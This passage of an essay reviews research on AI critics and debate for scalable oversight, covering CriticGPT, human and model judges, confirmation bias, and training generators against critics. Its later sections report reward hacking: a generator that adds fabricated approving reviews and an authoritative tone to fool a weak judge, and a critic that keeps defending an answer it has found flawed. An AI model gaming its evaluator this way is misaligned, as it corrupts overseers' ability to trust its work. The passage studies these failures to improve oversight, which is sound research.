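Code allows a stricter test, because people can usually establish whether a bug exists. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written. Contractors added subtle bugs to the programs and described each one. They then rated several critiques of each altered program, and CriticGPT was trained on those ratings. Knowing about one real bug helped the contractors tell a useful critique from one that merely sounded expert.

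CriticGPT found many more of the added bugs than other contractors did, although these contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On programs with ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. But this preference doesn't show that reading the model's critique helps people judge the program better.

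McAleese and colleagues came closer to answering that question when they gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. The edited critiques covered the serious problems more fully than the ones contractors wrote alone. They were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own critiques, but they contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors often kept or deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so they mainly filtered the list. The edited critiques still had more invented bugs and trivial complaints than the ones contractors wrote alone.

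Another check used answers in ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem in one, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because CriticGPT had selected the first group of answers and the reviewers had just read an argument for marking them down. But most of these tasks didn't involve code, so the critic was somewhat useful well outside its training.

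### How many false alarms will people tolerate?

CriticGPT's longer critiques caught more bugs and also invented more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they didn't know which setting would help raters most. OpenAI had to pick one when it built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe the choice with a formula for the value of showing a comment to an engineer:

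value = (chance it is right × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a correct comment saves an engineer an hour, checking any comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to twenty lost minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves the engineer ten minutes on average. One with a 30% chance loses the engineer six minutes on average, so the reviewer should leave it out.

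OpenAI accepted that its AI code reviewer would miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. A GPT-5 reviewer that could access the whole codebase and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that was given only the proposed change. A critic of alignment proposals would probably benefit in the same way from access to the data and working records behind them.

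By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, engineers altered their code after 52.7% of its comments. For changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, the figure was 46%. Engineers evidently found many comments worth acting on, but they may follow wrong comments or ignore correct ones. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer bug fixes after changes are merged, but no controlled comparison with engineers working unaided. They also warn that teams could treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

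The balance should be different for an alignment proposal, where a missed flaw could waste far more than an hour. If missing the flaw in the example would waste 100 hours, then by the formula a comment is worth showing even if it has only a one in 200 chance of being right. But the formula treats each comment separately. A reader who gets 200 such comments needs more than 30 hours to check them all, and will probably stop long before finding one that is right.

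### Debates about stories the judges hadn't read

The first results for debate with human judges were discouraging. In 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues published two experiments with human debaters. One appeared as *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions*, and the other had the same result with two-turn debates.

Longer debates did better in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used hard questions about science fiction stories roughly 28,000 characters long. Two debaters who had the story argued before a judge who didn't, one for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. Software marked genuine quotations from the story. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and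 judges, and 12 were on New York University's debate team.

A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated this with AI debaters and a larger group of paid judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used true-or-false claims about COVID-19 and judges who already had views on the subject.

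| Study | Material | Who argued | Right verdicts, consultancy | Right verdicts, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Stories hidden from the judge | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | Stories hidden from the judge | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories hidden from the judge | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |

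The second row shows no benefit. A likely reason is that GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers, so judges could often spot the error without hearing from an opponent. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. GPT-4 was also a poor debater that kept repeating the same quotations. Khan and colleagues used a stronger model, had it write 16 versions of each argument, and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. In their study, judges with no expert to help them were right 60% of the time, so both debate and consultancy helped.

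Many of the mistakes look fixable. When judges of human debates got the answer wrong, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had missed a clear argument in 38%. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either side could answer the other, so Michael and colleagues suggest requiring at least one more round. Letting judges ask questions may matter less than one would expect, since Khan and colleagues found the same accuracy whether judges took part in the debate or only read the finished transcript.

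Hiding the story from the judge makes debate look better than it might in other settings. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote that evidence. So some of debate's advantage comes from a second source of information, and we can't tell from these experiments how much comes from the exchange of arguments.

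The marked quotations matter just as much. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

Someone judging an alignment proposal can read all of it, so a critic adds little by quoting it. The material that the proposal leaves out is more like the hidden story. In Epoch AI's test, for example, a critic with access to the agents' working records could have quoted them to show the judge what the write-ups left out, provided the judge could trust the quotations. Such quotations wouldn't settle a dispute about how a method will work on a future model.

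### When the objection is wrong

The judges in the story experiments started with no opinion about the answer. Rahman and colleagues deliberately recruited people who had one. Of these, 34 shared the mainstream scientific view of COVID-19 and 34 were sceptical of it. Each person judged several claims before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy, in which the AI advisers had reference sources and cited them.

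Their consultancy sessions give the most direct evidence here of how a wrong objection affects a person's judgment. In 140 sessions, the judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it. Only 49% of these judges still had the right answer afterwards. In another 83 sessions, the judge began with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, and 75% of these judges switched to it. The consultant changed a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, but more judges had started with the right answer, so overall accuracy in these sessions fell from 62.8% to 58.7%.

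Debate mainly kept judges who were already right from switching to a wrong answer. Judges with mainstream views made that switch in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate didn't correct wrong answers significantly more often than consultancy did, however confident judges were at the start. A lone critic told to object is an extreme case, since most critics would sometimes agree with the judge. But the result is a good reason to let the generator reply before a rater gives a verdict.

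The experiment provides less evidence about strong bias than its design might suggest. Before any help, sceptics were right on 62.0% of claims in the debate sessions and people with mainstream views on 64.2%, so their general outlook made little difference to how they judged these particular claims. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for the mainstream group but only 4.7 points for the sceptics, and the latter could easily be due to chance.

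### Can people tell when they are wrong?

A developer might guard against wrong verdicts by acting only on verdicts that judges are sure of. When Khan and colleagues dropped every verdict in which the judge was less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Their judges tended to be underconfident.

Other judges were too confident, especially when they reported high confidence. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, verdicts with at least 95% confidence were right only 88% of the time. Rahman and colleagues' judges were also overconfident, particularly above 80%, and debate reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. Their average error, measured as the squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. On the usual scale, a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, which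 is better than these judges did after consultancy and only slightly worse than they did after debate.

Confident mistakes are the most dangerous kind in safety decisions because people don't recheck them. Whether an AI critic reduces them probably depends a lot on what the judge believed beforehand.

### Trusting the AI's answer

Consultancy is an easy baseline for debate to beat. Researchers make the consultant argue for a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right half the time. A model that chooses its own answers is usually right more often than that. If it is right 75% of the time, a method that brings judges to 73% accuracy does worse than accepting every answer unchecked.

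In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used this harder comparison in two experiments. The questions covered law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, and each had two possible answers. The model was right on three quarters of them, and the researchers told participants that it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. On their own they were right 55% of the time. After talking to GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes, they were right 71% of the time, still below the model's 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a debate with one turn each. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. People who had read both arguments did do better on the questions the model got wrong, which matter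 most to an overseer, but the researchers hadn't planned to test this.

The second experiment gave people far more time, with 106 freelancers each working through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also got a list of AI-written questions to look into, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word that the answer depended on. The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful, so a better critic might have helped.

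After 20 minutes of looking for evidence, people were more confident in the model's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This also happened when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and each one that people verify may make the conclusion seem safer. It was reasonable to trust the model at first because it was usually right, but if people's research had uncovered its errors, they should have become less sure of the wrong answers.

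GPT-4's help looks even less useful when compared with the results of a small extra group. These ten people researched the same questions online without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment. The group was too small to show that GPT-4's answers did harm, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to it at random. Still, reading a plausible answer first may have kept some capable people from working out their own.

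### Who knew what the model didn't?

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful result from 2022. Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could chat with a model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people working without it. This looked like evidence that people could get good answers from an unreliable model by questioning it carefully.

A simpler explanation for part of the result may be that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy beats either the person or the model working alone as long as people know some things that the model doesn't. But it involves no skill at catching the model's mistakes, and its advantage shrinks as models learn more. The evidence for this explanation is indirect. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be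 right, but people probably also have longer conversations about harder questions. The pattern also didn't appear in the reading questions that Bowman and colleagues used.

This explanation can't account for the debate experiments with hidden stories, because the judges knew almost nothing about the answer. It may apply to critics of code, where an experienced programmer recognises some bugs and accepts the critic's word on others. An alignment researcher who reviews an AI's proposal is in a similar position today. If future models know everything the researcher knows about the subject, the researcher will need to judge the argument itself.

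In the published version of their study, Recchia and colleagues (2026) say that their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested, and are little guide to the promise of AI-assisted oversight in general. Neither experiment gave people a critique of the model's answer. The participants weren't experts, and some may not have tried very hard. But in 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method of AI-assisted oversight had beaten showing people only the model's chosen answer. The debate studies in the table hadn't shown this either, because they compared debate with an expert that had to argue for whichever side it was given.

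None of these experiments used an alignment proposal. Somebody had planted the flaw, read the story or checked the claim, so the researchers knew the right answer and could tell when a judge was wrong. People reviewing a proposal have no known answer to check against, and they usually read the proposal before the criticism. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone who has to decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth about being aligned. That person may be inclined to believe the model, because it has been right about many other things and their employer may be hoping the answer is yes.

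## When does a critique change a weaker judge's verdict for the better?

The experiments with people don't establish when a critic helps someone who can already read the whole answer. Finding out would take thousands of careful human verdicts, so researchers often use a weaker AI model as the judge and stronger models as the generator and critic. The weaker model stands in for a person supervising an AI that knows more than they do.

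### What a model judge can stand in for

A model judge is cheap to run, and experimenters can give it the same answer with and without a critique because its first reading doesn't affect its second. A human reviewer who has already seen the critique can't judge the answer as if they hadn't. Experimenters can also replace the model judge or rewrite its instructions while keeping everything else the same.

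A model judge may not respond to a critique as a person would. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared models' ratings of debate speeches with people's. Some models agreed with the human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other, but strong models tended to give lower scores. Model judges also differ from one another. When Rahman and colleagues had models judge claims about COVID-19 and climate, GPT-4o did better with a strong consultant than with a weak one, while both consultants swayed a small Qwen model equally.

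These experiments are therefore useful for testing whether a critique contains enough information to correct a verdict, and how the judge must use that information. They are a poor guide to how reviewers would react if they were hurried or hoped the proposal was right.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended debate experiments from reading questions to mathematics, code, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Compared with having the judge answer alone, however, debate clearly helped only on reading tasks where the judge couldn't see the text. Results were mixed when the judge already had all the information.

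### Critics that are free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studies this harder case, in which the judge sees both the task and the answer. A model writes an answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then decides whether the answer is correct and gives its reasons. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model from the same family gives a verdict.

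In their version of consultancy, the generator always defends the answer it chose, and nobody replies. In one of two shorter conditions, the judge sees only the answer; in the other, the judge also sees the critic's first assessment.

The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. An answer is correct if it passes hidden tests, for the programming problems, or matches a hidden grid, for the puzzles. Working alone, the generators solved 61% to 74% of the tasks and the judges 13% to 65%.

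Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 because plain accuracy would give too high a score to a judge that approves everything. For the verdict "correct", F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of approved answers that are correct and R is the share of correct answers that the judge approves. F1 for "incorrect" is calculated the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If the generator is right 60% of the time, a judge that approves everything has 60% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 37.5 out of 100.

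*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), a later write-up by the same researchers, added competition mathematics. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100.

| Task | Generator and critic | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
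| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

In the first three rows, debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points. The next two rows show no clear difference. Elasky and colleagues count gains in five of the eight rows, the first three and two of the mathematics rows. A commenter worried that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, even if they are guesses. The researchers replied that plain accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points in the first three rows and by 2.5 and 5 points in the two mathematics rows.

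The mathematics results look weaker next to the answer-only column. For gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by six points but did no better than showing the judge the answer alone. Hearing the generator defend itself had made the judge worse, and the critic only brought it back to its answer-only level. With the smallest judge, debate did five points worse than the answer alone. Recchia and colleagues had asked for this kind of comparison in experiments with people. Compared with the answer alone, debate gained 15 to 19 points in the first three rows, about five in one mathematics row, and little or nothing elsewhere.

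Another problem with using mathematics as a test is that models often reached the right final answer through bad reasoning. In one example, the critic accepted a solution that depended entirely on an unproved claim, and its approval still counted as correct because the final answer matched the answer key.

The researchers also dropped several benchmarks. In an earlier experiment on one of them, BigCodeBench, debate had raised the false acceptance rate to 90%, from 30% when the judge saw only the answer. They found faults in 57% of its 1,140 tasks, which makes dropping it after a bad result less suspicious than it would normally be. One task asked for a series of dates including both the first and last day, but its test required one date too few. A critic's measured value depends on the quality of the answer key, so it is hard to measure on tasks that have none.

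### Which mistakes did the critic prevent?

Elasky and colleagues say that debate mostly stopped judges from approving wrong answers. Their counts support this for the larger Qwen pairing on code, where the judge approved about 60% of the wrong programs after consultancy. Debate reduced this by a large amount, but the judge still approved about 33%.

Opus shows a different pattern. The judge approved about 40% of the wrong grids when shown the answer alone, about 70% after consultancy, and about 47% after debate. But it also rejected about a third of the right grids when shown the answer alone, and almost none with a critic. Compared with no discussion, the critic mainly made an overly strict judge more lenient, which also slightly increased false acceptance. For a developer who mainly fears adopting a flawed proposal, that wouldn't be much of an improvement, even though the overall score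 rose by 15 points.

### The critic has to know more than the judge

Leike's hope for AI critics rested partly on the idea that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Evaluation was easier for every model in the five original pairings. The models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but correctly judged 76% to 91% of the answers they checked. However, evaluation was also easier in the two pairings where debate failed.

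Critiques helped in the three pairings where the critic was clearly better at classifying answers than the judge was alone. In those pairings, the judge's score with a critic came within three points of the critic's own. Critiques failed to help in the other two pairings, where the critic's macro-F1 was less than one point above the judge's (the smaller Qwen pairing) or slightly below it (gpt-oss).

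Elasky and colleagues then gave the code transcripts from the larger Qwen pairing to a stronger judge, the same model that had written them. The score after debate was almost unchanged, at 83.7, but the score after consultancy rose from 69.2 with the weaker judge to 80.5 with the stronger one. Debate's advantage therefore shrank from 14 points to about three. The critic mattered less because the stronger judge could find more of the mistakes itself.

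Changing the judge's instructions had a similar effect. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the generator's defence and to trace the program itself. When the researchers removed this advice, the weaker judge did better after consultancy and debate's advantage fell to 7.3 points, which they treat as the more reliable estimate. Under the original instructions, the judge had been reporting bugs that didn't exist. In one case, the generator and critic both correctly approved a program, but the judge rejected it over a fault that a line just above already prevented. But removing the same advice made the gpt-oss judge worse, so these results don't support a general rule about how sceptical a judge's instructions should be.

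### The judge has to check the criticism

The second condition concerns whether the judge still does its own checking when it sees a critique. Elasky and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus, read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the program or testing a new input. In the three successful pairings, judges checked in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time after consultancy, but only 31% after debate and 16% when it saw a single critique. The smallest Qwen judge also checked less when there was a critic. These two judges tended to summarise the argument and pick a side.

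This evidence is weaker than the scores. No person has verified the labels. There were only five pairings, and in each one the two conditions either both held or both failed, so nobody can tell how much each condition matters. The successful pairings also contained the most capable models.

Elasky and colleagues are less confident about the checking in the later write-up, where they say the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view much of the time. For the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable because critics tend to be wrong about harder questions. Still, a judge can write out a page of checking and agree with the critic anyway.

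Two of their cases are meant to show the difference between checking and repeating. In the first, a program has to build a tree of n nodes whose branch sizes add up to a requested number s, where a node's branch is the node and everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which comes from a star, where the root's branch has n nodes and every other node hangs directly from the root in a branch of one. The program should therefore have rejected any s below 2n − 1 as too small, but it rejected only those below n. Given n = 3 and s = 3, it answered "yes" and printed a tree whose total is five.

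Elasky and colleagues report that the judge, working alone, approved this program after retracing the sample cases. When a critic pointed out the star's lower bound, the judge checked the bound, tried a case with three nodes and a total of three, and rejected the program.

In the printed transcript, however, the critic had approved the program and reported no bugs. During the debate, it worked out the 2n − 1 bound in its reasoning and recognised that its approval might be wrong, but it cited an instruction not to change its position and kept defending the program. The judge found the failing case itself and marked both the generator and the critic wrong. The critic may have helped by accident, since the judge mentioned a mistake in the critic's check of a two-node tree in its verdict.

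The puzzle case printed in the paper is similar. The critic noticed that one quarter of the answer was a suspicious copy of the input, but dropped the objection and approved the answer. The judge returned to the objection, saw that no example contained two copies of the input, and rejected the answer. So a critic's reasoning can be useful even when its conclusion is wrong, and a critic should be able to revise its verdict when it finds a flaw late.

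In the second case, the judge was right to dismiss the critic's objection, although Elasky and colleagues present it as a judge ignoring good criticism. The program has to calculate how many grid points to block around a circle of radius n. Elasky and colleagues report that it failed at n = 0, as the critic said, and that the judge invented a special rule for zero to dismiss the objection. But the printed program contains that rule and gives the right answer at zero. The critic was criticizing a different program, which simply multiplies n by four.

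The verdict was still wrong, because the program's formula fits the three sample cases but fails in general. For n = 10 it gives 64, and the right answer is 56. The judge tried n = 10 but took the expected answer from the generator's own formula, then approved the program with 99% confidence. The critic had rejected a flawed program for a false reason, so a judge who checked only that reason would have found nothing wrong with the program.

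The scores in the table don't depend on these cases, but the cases explain the scores less well than Elasky and colleagues suggest. The cases also show that "the judge checked" can mean several things. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which analyses people checking a model's claims, distinguishes checks that can pass a false claim from checks that the person carries out incorrectly. The judge's test at n = 10 was of the first kind because it compared a formula with itself, which any formula would pass.

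Elasky and colleagues recommend two tests before relying on debate. A developer would check whether the critic is better than the judge at classifying a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong, and would read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's objections. Such a set is hard to get for alignment proposals.

### One critique did as well as a debate

Judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first assessment did about as well as those who read the full debate. In the three successful pairings, the two formats led to the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The rest of the debate changed some of the smallest judge's verdicts on code, turning 104 rejections into approvals and 28 approvals into rejections, but the score didn't improve.

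This seems to conflict with the human experiments, where debate protected people from a consultant who argued against a right answer. But that consultant had to object, whereas this critic could agree, so the generator had fewer false objections to answer. The generator's replies also did little when the critic was wrong. In one puzzle, the critic misread a 6 as a 7 in a correct answer and repeated the claim after the generator quoted the row back.

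The commenter who questioned macro-F1, and who had worked on earlier debate experiments, also made the more basic objection that the critic wasn't there to oppose the generator. The commenter therefore thought the set-up was less a debate than "a scaffolded grader", meaning one model with extra steps to help it mark answers, and that oversight research needs to test models that are really trying to beat each other.

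Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that their debates weren't adversarial: the instructions described a collaborative review in which both sides could win. They defend this as a fairer comparison with a consultant that chooses its own answer, and they plan to train models under both sets of rules. So far, their results cover ordinary mistakes by a generator that hasn't been trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training could change both the mistakes and the value of a reply.

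### What false alarms do to the accepted work

A critic can make judges reject more flawed work without improving the work they accept. Suppose an AI writes 100 alignment proposals, of which 20 are sound. This invented example compares a judge working alone with the same judge helped by each of three critics.

| Judge's help | Sound proposals accepted | Flawed proposals accepted | Share of accepted work that is sound |
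|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 48 of 80 | 27% |
| Accurate critic | 16 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 50% |
| Critic with many false alarms | 10 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 38% |
| Critic that can't tell sound from flawed | 6 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 27% |

All three critics cut false acceptance from 60% to 20%. The last one persuades the judge to reject two thirds of the proposals it would have accepted, in equal proportion among sound and flawed ones, so an accepted proposal is no more likely to be sound than before. A developer who looked only at the flawed proposals would miss this and rate the last critic as highly as the first. A critic makes accepted proposals more likely to be sound only if it removes a larger fraction of the flawed ones than of the sound ones.

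This qualifies Leike's point that wrongly rejecting good proposals matters less because the AI can always write more. To get 16 sound proposals, the developer with the accurate critic needs 100 proposals and accepts 16 flawed ones. With the last critic, the developer needs about 267 and accepts about 43 flawed ones.

The critics in the real experiment were much better than that. In the puzzles, they objected to fewer than 3% of correct answers. On code, the larger Qwen critic objected to about 5% of correct programs and the smaller one to about 16%. Elasky and colleagues think false objections were rarer in the puzzles because a judge can expose them more easily there. A made-up rule for a puzzle has to fit several worked examples, but a made-up trace of a program looks convincing to a judge that doesn't run the code. One critic traced a correct program, left out the step that updates a counter,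 and reported an output of −1 instead of 3. When the generator pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace.

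## Does training against a critic improve the work, or only change who must be persuaded?

The generators that Elasky and colleagues tested had not been trained against a critic. The objection to such training is that generators would learn to exploit whatever the judge and the critic both miss, so their proposals would become harder to fault without becoming sounder.

Writing the objection in symbols makes it easier to assess. Let x be a proposal and J(x) the score, between 0 and 1, that the judge gives it after reading it alone. Training without a critic pushes the generator towards

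max over x of J(x)

which is the proposal with the highest score, and possibly a flawed one that the judge overrates. A fixed critic, which the developers don't train any further, adds a critique C(x) for the judge to read. The generator now works towards

max over x of J(x, C(x))

A judge's score may measure a proposal's soundness much better when the judge also sees a critic's objections. But because the critic never changes, the score still depends only on the proposal, and the generator has thousands of training rounds in which to find where the score is wrong.

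Developers can also train the critic alongside the generator and reward it for lowering the score. The target then becomes

max over x of min over c of J(x, c)

where c is any critique the critic could write. A flaw that the critic misses today is no longer safe, because the critic gains by learning to find it. However, the critic gains just as much by lowering the score of a sound proposal, and it can only do that by misleading the judge.

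Some invented scores show what follows from this.

| Proposal | Judge alone | Judge with a fixed critic | Judge with the most damaging honest critique | Judge with the most damaging critique of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Has a flaw the judge misses | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Has a flaw the judge and the fixed critic both miss | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

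With the judge alone, the generator gets the most reward for one of the flawed proposals, and adding a fixed critic only shifts the top reward to the other flawed one. With a trained critic, the generator gets the most reward for the sound proposal, even in the last column, where misleading critiques have pushed every score below one half and the judge would reject all three proposals. Training requires the judge to rank sound work above flawed work, but not to reach correct verdicts. If the critic became so persuasive that every score fell to about zero, the ranking would vanish and the generator would have nothing to learn from.

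The formula also assumes that both sides learn their best moves in training, but the small models that Guan and Hou trained did not.

### The first successful training runs

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, were the first to show that training models to debate could make a judge more accurate. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they had trained on human verdicts. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points. Training a lone consultant made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

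Refutation seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading speeches for opposite answers by two consultants who couldn't see each other's. The models differed more in what they learned. Debaters came to quote almost twice as much from the story, while consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The researchers then had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models. Debaters that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but the link was much weaker for consultants (0.51). The consultants had partly learned what worked on one particular judge, as the objection predicts for a generator with no opponent.

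These debaters had to defend whichever answer they were given, so they couldn't respond to criticism by finding a better one. The experiment therefore tested the judge's verdicts, not the quality of the work.

### A generator that chooses its own answer

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF except that a model gives the scores. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both generator and critic, with different instructions for each role. Using the same weights for both roles may give them the same blind spots. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout.

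The tasks were problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems by itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it.

In each round, the generator wrote a solution and the critic wrote a short critique. The judge read both and decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers asked the judge eight times, then gave the generator a reward of r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic 1 − r. Neither reward depended on the true answers. The comparison runs had no critic, so the judge saw only the solution. A further run rewarded the generator for matching the true answers, as a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

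To track how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP is the number of correct answers the judge approves, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it approves and FN the correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0. Like macro-F1, the MCC reveals when a judge approves too many answers. If 75 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge approves 70 of those and 15 of the 25 wrong ones, its accuracy is 80% but its MCC is only 0.40. Kenton and colleagues count a falling MCC as reward hacking.

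The generator's peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% when trained without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when trained on the true answers. The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points, or about 45%, between training on the judge's reward alone and training on the true answers. That percentage is uncertain because it divides one small difference by another and the 77.3% comes from a single run. If the 77.3% had been one point higher or lower, the 45% would have been about 37% or 57%.

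The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy and the judge's MCC fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the MCC held steady for much longer. Developers without an answer key wouldn't know to stop training at the peak, because they see only the reward, which keeps rising.

Slower learning may explain some of this stability. To keep the two roles in balance, Kenton and colleagues trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and only about half of each batch trained the generator's role. A generator that changes slowly will take longer to learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a detailed explanation of why debate kept the judge's performance stable.

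### What the generator learned with and without an opponent

When its solutions received no response, the generator learned to add remarks that read as though a critic or the judge had already checked and approved them. About 90% of its solutions contained such remarks 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared the problem faulty. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

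In one of the printed problems, a boss adds nine numbered letters to the top of a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The generator counted 2⁷ = 128 possibilities because any of letters 1 to 7 might still be in the pile, but it wrongly assumed that letter 9 would always arrive next and be typed first. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might already be done or might arrive at any point while the secretary works through the pile. The generator followed its wrong answer with several imaginary favourable reviews, and the judge repeated the argument and approved it.

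Generators trained with a critic didn't show this behaviour late in training, though they still took shortcuts. In a second printed case, the critic worked as its designers hoped. The generator had to minimise the product of two quantities that add up to 8. It worked out a lower limit for one of them and assumed the quantity could reach it, which gave a minimum of about 15.86. The critic correctly explained, in fewer than 100 words, that no positive numbers reach that limit (the true minimum is about 15.97). The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the answer.

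Skill at persuasion also carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics. When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, a generator rewarded for correct answers did much worse on unfamiliar ones, while a generator rewarded by the judge alone lost less of its ability to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every question, whereas a given piece of mathematics helps with only some questions. If so, training on a few tasks where the judge is easy to fool could worsen a generator's behaviour on many others.

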